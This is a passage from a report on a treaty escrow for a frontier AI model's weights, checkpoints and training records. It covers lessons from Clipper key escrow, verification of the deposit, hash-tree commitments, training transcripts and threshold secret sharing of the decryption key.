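The same group and several other researchers returned to the subject in 2015, when police and intelligence officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. Their report, *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that mandatory access would do even more damage than it would have done in the 1990s, because far more of daily life depended on secure networks. It also asked which governments would get access to a service with users all over the world, and who would decide.

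Denning and Smid had already answered part of this critique. They call wiretaps essential for preventing and solving serious crimes. They also point out that banks and armed forces have long divided critical secrets between people, as when two officers must each enter a code to launch a missile. Clipper's designers applied the same principle throughout. The custodians had no machine that could decrypt calls, the people who programmed the chips couldn't act as custodians, and nobody ever needed to see a key. Auditors' reviews of the logs might catch abuse only afterward, but would also deter it. However, Denning and Smid explicitly don't assess how well the safeguards would work, and Clipper never became popular enough to test them.

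Part of the disagreement is about scale. Denning and Smid mainly describe an interim system, in which pairs of officers carried disks from a safe to a single prototype machine. The critics worried about something more like its planned replacement, which would send keys electronically within two hours. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not difficult to build a small system that recovers keys according to some policy. A treaty escrow would look much more like the interim system.

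### Later disputes over lawful access

In 2011 Blaze could argue that police had managed well without escrow. The latest federal report at the time listed 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators had come across encryption in only six of those cases, and it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the messaging apps that now encrypt conversations by default, so they don't show how much evidence police lose today.

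Events since then have strengthened the security argument. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build networks that can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, American officials found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The wiretap systems had a weakness similar to that of key escrow. Both collect sensitive information for the government, so a foreign intelligence service that breaks in can learn a great deal, including whom the government is watching.

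Britain and the United States are close allies with a long history of sharing intelligence, but in 2025 they disagreed over whose law should control access to Apple users' encrypted backups. According to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple in January to provide access to the backups, including those of users in other countries. Apple had no key to provide, because the backup feature left the keys with users, and in February it withdrew the feature from Britain. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users. State A and State B would also have to agree on whose law controls access to the escrowed model weights, which are far more valuable than the backups.

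### Where the comparison holds

Clipper and an escrow of Model M differ in ways that make some of the old objections much weaker and others stronger.

| | Clipper | Escrow of Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | A key for every device, potentially millions | One sealed model and its key |
| Openings | Routine, with a planned response time of two hours | Rare, perhaps never |
| Notice | None to the user | State A knows and can object |
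| Who wants the deposit to be genuine | The government, which takes no part in the call | State B, which can take part in the sealing |
| What one key exposes | The calls of one device | The whole model |
| Higher authority | American courts | None |

The objections based on scale mostly don't apply to a single deposit. The custodians can know everyone entitled to ask for it, take days over a request, and keep the key in a safe with no network connection. Abelson and colleagues suggest that a company keep its backup keys in a bank's safe deposit box, and note that this prudent method is incompatible with almost immediate access. A treaty doesn't need such speed. Since the opening isn't secret, State A can also watch for misuse more closely than any custodian would.

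Cost isn't a serious obstacle either. NIST estimated that Clipper's escrow would take $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The annual cost is about 3 percent of the roughly $500 million that the 16,000 chips in Model M's case would cost, though prices have risen a lot since 1994.

The parties' interests also differ. In a Clipper call, neither the sender nor the receiver had any reason to want a valid access field. Blaze describes the government as a third party that took no active part in the communication and could do little to protect itself once the chips were in use. State B would be in a much better position, because it can insist on checks before State A seals the deposit and refuse the deposit if it fails them. In return, State A gets evidence about State B's models and a way to clear its name.

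But a state can agree to an escrow without wanting it to work. If State A has broken the cap, it has the same motive as Blaze's hypothetical user to make a deposit that passes every check but is useless when opened. It could also obey the rules for M and train another model in secret, just as a criminal could have ignored Clipper and bought different encryption.

A leaked key does more harm when it protects an entire model than when it protects one telephone. Suppose, for illustration, that a custodian has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking any given key. With a million telephones, about a thousand users a year would lose their privacy, and each could get a new device. With Model M, the chance of leaking the entire model would be about 1 percent over ten years, and a new key would not make it secret again. Security that is acceptable for telephones might therefore be inadequate for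 weights.

Clipper's rules also depended on a legal system that the treaty lacks. Investigators needed lawful authority for a wiretap, the Justice Department would investigate if they kept a key too long, and Congress could hold officials accountable. If State B copied M during an opening, State A could protest, retaliate or leave the treaty, but it couldn't count on a court to impose a penalty. Many of Clipper's safeguards only recorded misuse so that someone could punish it later. Safeguards that make copying physically difficult are more important under a treaty.

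### Custody, trust and abuse

Clipper split each key between two custodians, but both were agencies of the US government. A thief would have had to rob both, so the split offered some protection against outsiders and dishonest employees. It offered much less against a president who wanted both halves. State A and State B should therefore consider how many of the custodians are independent of each other. Five custodians give little protection against State B if any three can open the deposit and three depend on State B for money or security.

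Clipper's separation of duties is worth copying. The custodians couldn't decrypt anything with the material they held, and the investigators' machine couldn't decrypt anything without that material. The people who hold shares of M's key should not also have the encrypted weights, and neither group should control the computer used to decrypt them. Keeping backup copies of each share at a second site protects against fire or sabotage, but that site must be guarded too.

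Both states must be able to examine the full design to trust it. The NSA had to keep Skipjack secret because the cipher was also the incentive to accept escrow, and publishing it would have let people use it without escrow. A treaty doesn't need a secret cipher, since State A already has access to strong public encryption. The two states can use ciphers that cryptographers around the world have studied, and later escrow methods that let each custodian check its share on receipt. They must also review the whole procedure, because Blaze defeated Clipper's escrow without breaking the cipher, which is where reviewers had looked for weaknesses.

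His attack also shows that what a check verifies matters more than its length. A longer checksum would have stopped random guessing, but the receiving chip still couldn't have confirmed that the access field contained the real session key. A commitment to M's encrypted file has the same limitation, since the hash would match even if State A had sealed the wrong model.

To limit abuse, an opening should release as little as possible. Clipper gave investigators a key to all of a device's calls, even when the court order covered only a certain period. If M's weights, code, checkpoints and training records all had the same key, a dispute over one training record would expose everything. Separate keys would let the custodians open the relevant records first and keep the weights sealed unless the examiners needed them. Clipper's practice of approving a particular machine for each decryption would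 also help, because it gives both states a specific computer to inspect beforehand. Erasing the key afterward would help much less, since anyone who had copied the weights while they were readable would no longer need it.

The NSA learned of the flaw before Clipper was in wide use because it had let an outsider experiment with the hardware and publish the results. State A and State B could deliberately arrange a similar test before M goes into escrow. They could run the entire procedure with a harmless model and invite each other's specialists to cheat. One team would try to seal a worthless file in place of the model without being detected, and another would try to take away a copy when the escrow is opened. If either succeeded, the two states could redesign the procedure before putting M at risk.

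## Making the deposit and proving it genuine

State A has agreed to seal M's weights, code, checkpoints and training records. State B can insist on checks before the sealing, but afterward nobody can inspect the deposit unless a trigger occurs. If State A deposits the wrong file, State B may not discover the error until the middle of the dispute the deposit was supposed to settle.

### What to put in

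| Item | Size for Model M | Suspicion it could help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 terabytes | State A is running a different model from the one it declared, or M has a forbidden ability |
| 1,000 checkpoints | 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) | Training took a different course from the declared one |
| Training code and settings | Probably under a gigabyte | Each training step used more operations than declared |
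| Training data, in the order used | About 33 terabytes | M trained on more data than declared, or on prohibited data |
| Logs of chip use and power | Depends on the level of detail | The chips did work that the declared run doesn't explain |

The size of the training data follows from the declared compute. A dense model needs about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it trains on, so 5 x 10^25 operations imply about 8 trillion tokens. Each token takes about 4 bytes to store.

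Settling a dispute over compute requires several of these items together. An examiner who has two neighboring checkpoints, the code, and the data used between them can repeat that stretch of training and see whether it leads from the first checkpoint to the second. Without the data or the code, the checkpoints are much weaker evidence.

A thousand checkpoints over M's five weeks of training means saving one about every 50 minutes. Two petabytes is a minimum, because repeating the training exactly also requires the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. Even at two bytes each, these would triple the total to 6 petabytes.

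Storage is still cheap compared with training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive. At that price, 2 petabytes would cost $90,000 and 6 petabytes would cost $270,000. Secure storage with spare copies would cost several times more, but the chips that trained M cost about $500 million. Sending 2 petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than 18 days, so the two states would probably move the drives by truck.

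Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. The checkpoints and data show how State A's developer builds its models, and Baker and colleagues note that training data may include medical records or classified intelligence. One option they suggest is keeping only a sample. State A would give State B a hash of every record, and State B would choose some of the hashes without seeing the records behind them. State A would then have to keep only the chosen records. State A might agree to deposit the data for 100 of M's 1,000 training segments even if it would refuse to deposit all of it, but State B could never re-run the other 900.

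### Who holds a readable copy

The simplest deposit is in plaintext, so the custodian can read the weights even if State A later refuses to cooperate. But the custodian can also read them at any other time, and so can a dishonest technician or a foreign intelligence service that gets into the vault. State A would have to accept that risk for as long as the deposit exists, to reassure State B about a refusal that may never happen.

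Alternatively, the custodian holds the encrypted weights while others hold shares of the key. State A's refusal then does not prevent decryption if the other holders can supply enough shares to rebuild the key and a copy of the encrypted file is outside State A's territory. If they need State A's share, its refusal does prevent decryption.

State A would prefer to keep the weights at home and deposit only a commitment to them. The custodian would then hold nothing worth stealing, but if State A refused to produce the file, State B would have only the 64-character commitment, from which it could not recover the model.

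A treaty can penalize a state for refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses, as in nuclear nonproliferation, and that the treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) draws a similar comparison with financial audits. The presumption is weaker if State A claims that a fire destroyed the drives, or that it now expects State B to steal M during the examination. Either claim could be true, and State B would have no way to check how much compute M took.

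State A can also obstruct an opening by doing nothing. A readable file may not be enough if the weights run only with particular software on particular machines, and only staff at State A's developer know how to set it up. So the deposit should include the exact software versions, a description of the hardware, and instructions that an outside engineer has followed successfully.

Ciphertext is the best choice for M. It protects the model from a single dishonest custodian and, unlike a bare commitment, gives State B something to decrypt.

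### The wrong model in the box

A sealed deposit could contain random numbers, an older model, or a smaller one that State A trained for the purpose, and the published hash would match in every case.

Honest depositors make mistakes too. Companies that license software sometimes have the developer deposit the source code (the human-readable version of the program) with an escrow agent, in case the developer goes bankrupt and leaves them with a program nobody can repair. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that more than 76 percent of the deposits it analyzed were incomplete. In 92 percent of cases its engineers needed more input from the developer before they could compile the code (turn it into a working program), and 38 percent of deposits had no configuration or build instructions. These figures are undated, cover only deposits that someone sent for testing, and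 come from a company that was selling the tests. But even if they exaggerate the problem, they suggest that honest developers will often leave something out.

Iron Mountain's standard inspection was only visual. If the paperwork listed three CDs labeled A, B and C, staff counted three CDs and read the labels. For an extra fee, a customer could choose among four levels of testing, each of which has an equivalent for M.

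| Level | Software escrow | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the contents and look for build instructions | Check that every declared checkpoint, data file and program is present |
| 2 | Compile the code from the deposited files alone | Load the weights and run them without help from the developer |
| 3 | Compare the result with the program the customer uses | Compare the sealed copy's outputs with those of the deployed model |
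| 4 | Run the program and test that it works fully | Repeat some segments of the training |

The third level is the main defense against a substituted model. The two states could carry it out as follows:

1. State A's developer records M's answers in ordinary use, along with the inputs and the random seeds. (A seed is the number that determines a program's supposedly random choices.) State B selects a sample.
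2. State A loads the weights and code onto what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both states have inspected, with no outside connection and no permanent storage.
3. The cluster runs the sampled inputs again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.
4. If they match, the same cluster encrypts the weights it has just tested. Nobody can swap the file between the test and the sealing.
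5. The cluster decrypts the result once to confirm that the key works. It then releases the encrypted file and its hash, passes the key to its holders, and erases everything else.

State B has to choose the sample because State A might run M for most customers and another model for the rest. If the other model handles 1 percent of requests, the chance that a random sample of 300 requests misses it is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. With 100 requests, it would be 37 percent.

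Step 3 is harder than it sounds, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the operations can change the result. Baker and colleagues give the example of a chip that stores any number above 127 as 127. It calculates (127 + 50) - 50 as 77, but 127 + (50 - 50) as 127. They list six obstacles to getting the same answer each time and describe a fix for each, including recording the seeds, using whole-number arithmetic, and repeating any calculation in which a rare hardware error may have occurred. One obstacle affects only models that send each input to a few of their parts, so it doesn't apply to M.

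*EigenAI* (2026), a paper by the developers of a system for checking AI outputs, claims that repeated runs can match bit for bit if the model, chip type, input and seed are the same. *DiFR* (2025) tolerates small differences and measures how far the recorded answer is from what a trusted copy would have produced with the same seed. Within 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly tell a model from a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits. An entirely different model should be easier to detect. But tolerating any difference gives a cheat a little room, so exact repetition would be better for M.

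A full run may not always be necessary. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the operator record the intermediate values inside the network. The verifier then follows a few random paths through the network and checks the values along them against the true weights. This could make frequent checks practical after the first deposit.

Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the models themselves instead of their answers. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from the machine's owner. If the deployed model runs in one, the chip can report a hash of the weights and code, which should match the hash of the sealed copy. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

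Each of these tests links the sealed copy to a model in use. If State A offers the public a modest model, seals a copy of it and keeps a stronger one for its intelligence services, every answer will match. The tests also don't show how State A trained M, which the two states want the deposit to help establish.

### A declaration revealed in steps

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presents a method for committing to a large set of records and revealing them gradually, designed for nuclear arms control talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a set of targets if the talks failed.

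The method uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose there are four sites. North Korea hashes its entry for each site, hashes the results for sites 1 and 2 together, and does the same for sites 3 and 4. It then hashes these two combined hashes together and publishes the result, called the top hash. To reveal site 4 later, it hands over the entry for that site, the hash of site 3 and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. The United States hashes the entry, combines the result with the other two hashes in the same order, and checks that it gets the published top hash, all without learning anything about the other three sites.

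Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the map of the real country, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. The grid covers 7 degrees by 6 degrees, so it has 7 x 6 x 60^2 = 151,200 points. Every point has its own entry in the tree, even if nothing is there, although Philippe and colleagues expect only about 100 to 200 sites. A point's coordinates, written in binary, form an 18-digit number that gives the path from the top of the tree to its entry. Proving any one entry therefore takes 18 other hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes each.

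Each entry contains a secret random number. Without it, the United States could calculate the hash for an empty point and find the sites by looking for entries that differed. A second random number, from the inspectors, proves that North Korea prepared the entry recently. The entry also gives the facility's type and status, and the hash of another message that lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. This lets North Korea reveal that a storage site exists while keeping its contents secret until just before an inspection.

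North Korea would first freeze production and promise not to move weapons between sites. It would then open entries as the talks progressed, and inspectors would compare each with what they found at the site. Choosing sites at random would give inspectors more confidence, though North Korea might insist on starting with the ones the United States already knew about. If American intelligence suspected a site that North Korea hadn't revealed, the United States would supply the coordinates, and North Korea would have to reveal whether the entry for that location was empty. If North Korea had declared the site, inspectors could visit it later. Otherwise, it would have to accept a special inspection. The risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to make the list complete from the beginning.

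The hash tree can't guarantee that the list is true. North Korea could leave out a site that it expected nobody to find, and the top hash would still be valid. It could also stop revealing entries at any time, because this "escrow" has no custodian and all the information stays in North Korea. The scheme is designed this way so that North Korea can keep its secrets if the talks collapse. State B, however, needs access to M even if State A stops cooperating, so a hash tree for M should accompany a sealed deposit, not replace it.

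The method also depends on the hash function. With a 256-bit hash, finding two entries with the same hash by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, and reconstructing an entry from its hash about 2^256. Researchers have found shortcuts for older functions, including the widely used SHA-1. Like Harack and colleagues, Philippe and colleagues suggest using several functions together. They would also make new commitments if doubts arose.

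A tree for M could have one entry for each checkpoint, with others for the data and logs of each training segment. A thousand checkpoints need 10 levels, so State A could prove, using 10 hashes, that a checkpoint belonged to the original deposit. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed a similar tree for ordinary AI training, with the developer disclosing the data for a few steps and keeping the rest private.

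Commitments are most valuable when a state makes them early. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) argued that states could commit to their warhead records years before any treaty required it, and later use those records to show where a particular warhead had come from. For an AI model, the developer would publish hashes during training, before knowing which parts someone will question.

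### Shavit's training transcripts

In 2023 Shavit described how governments might check the history of a training run. His scheme would monitor chips from the factory onward, but two of its parts matter for a deposit.

The first is a record made by the chips. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. At random moments, built-in software would briefly pause a chip, copy that portion and calculate its hash. The chip's owner would keep the copy, and the software would store the hash in protected memory on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. If the timing were predictable, the owner could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

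Inspectors would need to examine relatively few chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and each logs a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 x 10^26 operations if they examined about 60 chips a year. The guarantee applies to runs well past the legal limit, ideally twice the limit, because snapshots taken before a run passes the limit look like those from a legal run. A treaty with a strict cap could set the inspectors' threshold at half the cap.

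The second part is a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the data in order, and a series of checkpoints. The owner would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. Inspectors would check it by choosing pairs of neighboring checkpoints and repeating the training between them on a trusted cluster. They accept a segment if

||W' - W|| < e

where W is the later checkpoint in the transcript, W' is the result of the repeat, the bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, and e is a small allowance for hardware noise. The cluster reports only whether the transcript passed.

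At the chip speed used earlier for M, repeating one of its 1,000 segments would take about 580 H100-days. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could check 20 segments in less than 12 days. If State A secretly did twice the declared training in every segment, the first check would probably expose it. If it hid all the extra training in a single segment, 20 random checks would have only a 2 percent chance of finding it. But the weights would probably change unusually far in that segment, so inspectors should also check the segments with the largest changes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this rule of thumb and notes that no method of the time had a formal security guarantee.

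Shavit's transcripts build on a method called proof of learning, which lets a developer show that it trained a particular model. Other researchers soon found ways to forge those proofs. A treaty faces a harder version of the problem, because a cheating state knows the true history of its model and might spend more compute on a forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit left a secure method as an open problem, but he suggested some defenses:

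- The starting weights must come from a public random procedure and a short seed. A state can't then present the second half of a long run as a complete run of its own.
- The developer publishes a hash of its settings and data before training starts, when it can't know what the chips will record.
- Inspectors keep some of their tests secret, so a forger can't prepare for all of them.

The second defense doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and produces much of its training data along the way.

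M finished training before the two states designed its escrow, so its chips recorded no snapshots for inspectors. State A could have spent months preparing a false transcript. To make this harder, State B should ask for records that someone outside the developer kept during training, such as the electricity supplier's bills, and compare them with the transcript before the sealing. For M's successor, the two states can require commitments from the first day of training.

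### Work since 2023

Later research has reduced the resources needed to produce these records. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the training program adds a signed entry to a chain after every step. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the weights, a much smaller result that the program gets by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of numbers. The system then repeats randomly chosen steps. An illicit change must either show up in the fingerprint or alter so many weights that a repeat is likely to catch it.

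They tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the extra work increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. M is about 500 times larger than that model. Their practical version also relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer, and assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research competition, but State B shouldn't make it about State A's intelligence services.

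Pure cryptographic proofs would avoid that assumption, but they remain slow. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one step for M could take more than a day.

*OVIG* (2026) fixes the starting model, data, seeds and order of training in advance. The checkpoints and data stay private, and only the top hashes of their trees go on a public record. State A and State B could likewise publish the top hashes and keep the files under seal. However, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which describes a similar chain of training records, cautions that such a chain shows only that nobody has altered the records, not that the training happened as recorded. Somebody still has to repeat part of the training to check that. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed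 to fool such repeats among the unsolved research problems.

### Depositing a model that changes

Developers keep adjusting a model after its release, so a deposit may be out of date within two months. The domain name industry has dealt with a similar problem for years, because registrars, the companies that sell internet addresses, must deposit their customer records in case they go out of business. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, requires a full deposit every week in its *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024). The largest registrars must also deposit their changes on the other days. The escrow agent checks every record, rejects the whole deposit if it finds any error, and tells ICANN within 24 hours whether the deposit was valid, faulty or missing.

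This works on a large scale. The registries that run top-level domains such as .com follow a related standard, RFC Editor's *Registry Data Escrow* (2020). According to the IETF, the group that develops internet standards, escrow agents confirm to ICANN daily that more than 1,200 top-level domains are making compliant deposits.

Depositing only the changes would save little space for M, because further training usually alters nearly all the weights slightly. A full copy every week for a year would take up only 104 terabytes, about 5 percent of the space for the checkpoints. Testing is the larger burden, since each new version needs another session on the trusted cluster. Iron Mountain advised its customers to test every update of critical software and at least every major version of other software.

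A workable rule for M would separate commitments from deposits. State A would commit to every version it releases by publishing a hash of it, which takes almost no effort. Each signed commitment would include a hash of the one before, as Philippe and colleagues suggest for weapons declarations, so State A couldn't later rewrite the sequence. State A would make a full, tested deposit whenever M had received another 5 x 10^23 operations of training, or 1 percent of the declared total. M could go through 100 such deposits before reaching the cap. Between deposits, State B could compare M's current answers with those of the latest committed version, at times of its own choosing, to check that State A wasn't releasing versions without committing to them.

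ICANN's rules require some escrow agents to erase deposits after a year, unless the agent and the registrar agree to extend the period. The custodians of M should keep old versions for much longer, because State B may have suspicions about a version that State A stopped using long ago.

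## Dividing the keys so that no party can open alone

After the trusted cluster has tested and encrypted M, it still has the 32-byte key in memory. The cluster divides the key into shares, then erases it. The two states have to decide how many shares to make, how many are needed to decrypt M, and whether State A should have one.

### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key into shares. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that line. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the key, but a single share lies on many lines.

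Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The cluster picks a random slope, say 7, and calculates 11 + 7x for each holder. It works modulo 17, dividing each result by 17 and keeping only the remainder.

| Holder (x) | 11 + 7x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |

Holders 1 and 2 can see that the line rises from 1 to 8, so its slope is 7. Going back one step from 1 gives 1 - 7 = -6, which is 11 modulo 17. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope and go back two steps from 8, which also gives -6. For holders 1 and 3, the line rises by 14 over two steps, so the slope is again 7.

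Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share alone. A secret of 0 with a slope of 1 would also have produced a share of 1, and so would a secret of 5 with a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits the share with exactly one slope, and the cluster chose the slope at random, so even unlimited computing power couldn't identify the right secret.

For a threshold of three, the cluster uses a curve with an extra x squared term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve. For a real 256-bit key, it replaces 17 with a prime number slightly larger than 2^256. Each share is then about as long as the key.

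### Checking, refreshing and using the shares

A faulty or dishonest dealer (whoever divides the key) could hand out shares that don't fit together, and the holders might find out only when they tried to open the deposit. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check on receipt. In the version that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the dealer also publishes a few numbers that fix the line without showing it. For the line above, the dealer could use powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps, and publish 8^11 = 23 and 8^7 = 72. Holder 2, whose share is 8, then makes two calculations modulo 103:

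8^8 = 61

23 x 72^2 = 61

The results match, so the share is on the line. A false share of 9 would have given 76. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 23 to the secret by trying every exponent, but nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

A large quantum computer could, however, recover the key from the published numbers. Torben Pedersen's 1991 variant mixes in further random numbers, so that the published values reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power an attacker has. This makes it the better choice for a deposit that may stay sealed for decades. Both methods show that the shares belong to one secret, but not that the secret opens M. The cluster's test decryption confirms that it does, as long as the same cluster then divides the key.

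Over ten years, a thief could steal one share early on and two more much later. To keep the thief from combining them, the holders refresh their shares from time to time. They create a random line whose secret is zero, such as 5x, and add its points to their own. The shares 1, 8 and 15 become 6, 1 and 13, which lie on the line 11 + 12x, so the secret is still 11. A thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one would get 1, not 11. In practice every holder contributes a random line, so that nobody knows the total. A thief then has to steal enough shares between one refresh and the next. This works only if the holders erase their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have. Refreshing also can't help once somebody has the key, because the key stays the same.

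When the holders combine their shares on one computer, whoever controls that computer has the whole key. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder apply its share to the encrypted data on its own machine and send only the result. Enough of these results together yield the decrypted data. This works because the secret is a fixed combination of the shares, and the results can be combined in the same way. For holders 1 and 2, the secret is twice the first share minus the second (2 x 1 - 8 = -6, or 11 modulo 17). The holders can also create the shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

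For M, the cluster would encrypt each part of the deposit with a separate file key, then encrypt those file keys with a public key whose matching private key is split among the holders. But threshold decryption protects only the private key. The computer that decrypts the weights still needs their file key, and after decryption it contains a working copy of M.

The usual forms of threshold decryption also rely on problems that a quantum computer could solve. Newer ones rely on lattice problems, which are thought to resist quantum computers. An abstract by Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo, posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), lists drawbacks of the existing lattice schemes. In some, the data that each holder must send grows steeply with the number of holders or the threshold. Others are proven secure only against weakened attackers. With five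 holders, the amount of data hardly matters, but the weaker proofs do. Shamir's basic sharing doesn't depend on any hard mathematical problem, so until better lattice schemes exist, it may be safer to combine the shares on a computer that both states have inspected.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold makes it easier for thieves or conspirators to open the deposit, while a high one makes it more likely that missing shares will keep it shut. Suppose there are five holders, and each has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when an opening is due. Under 3 of 5, the opening fails if at least three are unavailable. If their absences are independent, the probability is:

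10 x 0.05^3 x 0.95^2 + 5 x 0.05^4 x 0.95 + 0.05^5 = 0.0012

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. If each holder also has a 10 percent chance of being compromised at some point, whether by theft, bribery or its own government, the same method gives the chance that enough of them are compromised to open the deposit improperly.

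| Threshold | Too few holders available | Enough holders compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |

The 5 and 10 percent figures are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Requiring all five shares makes theft very unlikely, but nearly one opening in four would fail. Requiring any three keeps the risks of theft and failed opening each below 1 percent. There is a reasonable case for requiring four, since an absent holder may come back but a leaked model can't be recalled.

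Adding holders can reduce both risks. If opening required five of nine holders, and the rates for each holder stayed the same, too few holders would be available about 0.003 percent of the time, and enough would be compromised about 0.09 percent of the time. But the two states would have to find four more holders as reliable and independent as the first five.

### When holders lose their keys

The IACR, whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, used a 3-of-3 scheme for its own election in 2025. heise online's *WTF* reports that the election was for seven posts. The association used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots, and gave each of three trustees part of the decryption key. It required all three parts to stop any two trustees from colluding, according to its statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). One trustee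 then irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could count the votes.

Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies the trustee as Moti Yung, an expert on this subject who co-wrote the paper on attacks against Clipper and other escrow systems and helped invent share refreshing. The association decided to hold the election again with a threshold of 2 of 3. One of Schneier's readers objected that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule had prevented. At the rates assumed above, the change reduces the chance of a failed opening from 14 percent to 0.7 percent but raises the chance of an improper one from 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent. Another reader suggested 3 of 5, which would still stop any two colluding trustees and would work even if two keys were lost.

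An association can repeat a vote, but State B could hardly expect State A to make a new, honest deposit of M during a dispute about the old one.

Backup copies can also fail. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes because it couldn't decrypt them. Decryption required two passwords, one from the canton's administrators and one from its electoral commission. A spokesman told Swissinfo that staff had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none had worked (*E-voting debacle in Basel*).

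Other Swiss cantons that use or plan to use electronic voting then reviewed their own procedures, which Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026) describes in detail. Each password has 50 random characters, partly so that nobody can memorize it, and staff store it on three USB sticks. A stick erases itself after ten wrong PINs. Before every vote, staff decrypt a test ballot box by the same procedure they will use for the real one. But a test with one stick doesn't show that the other two work, and three similar sticks in one office can all fail for the same reason. The cantons now also keep a copy of the administrators' password on the encrypted disk of an offline computer, and have changed their checklist to make sure that every backup works.

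Swissinfo reported that Basel's prosecutors had opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud. Outsiders can't easily tell a lost key from a withheld one. If a holder friendly to State A announced that its share of M's key had stopped working, State B would probably suspect the holder of withholding it.

The managers of the internet's root key have planned more thoroughly for failures. This key signs the top level of the domain name system so that computers can check that the address records they receive are genuine. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), a speaker explains that the key is kept in tamper-resistant devices, two at each of two sites on opposite sides of the United States. Of the 21 volunteers from the internet community who take part, 14 help operate the devices at roughly quarterly ceremonies, and the other seven hold recovery shares for use if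 the devices fail. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2024) also requires encrypted copies of the key on two smartcards for each site.

Several of these practices would suit M. The regular ceremonies are likely to reveal a broken device before it is needed in an emergency. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 12 people in reserve, from countries including Morocco, Taiwan and the Netherlands. It also shows that some recovery holders have served since 2010, while others took over in 2022 and 2024. M's holders should also have named successors and store their shares on devices from different manufacturers. Every few months, they can prove that they still have their shares by using them to answer a random challenge, and others can check the answers against the numbers the dealer published.

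The shares are spread across several countries, but both root key sites are in the United States, so control is less widely spread. An older plan, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the root key itself among several organizations. M's escrow needs something closer to that, because State A and State B won't both trust a single operator.

### Allied states are not independent

The percentages in the threshold table are reliable only if one holder's failure makes no other failure more likely, which is unlikely when the holders are states. Allies share intelligence, often buy the same security equipment, and may rely on the same great power for their defense. A spy who gets into one ally's network may find a way into the others, and if one ally abandons the treaty, the rest could follow.

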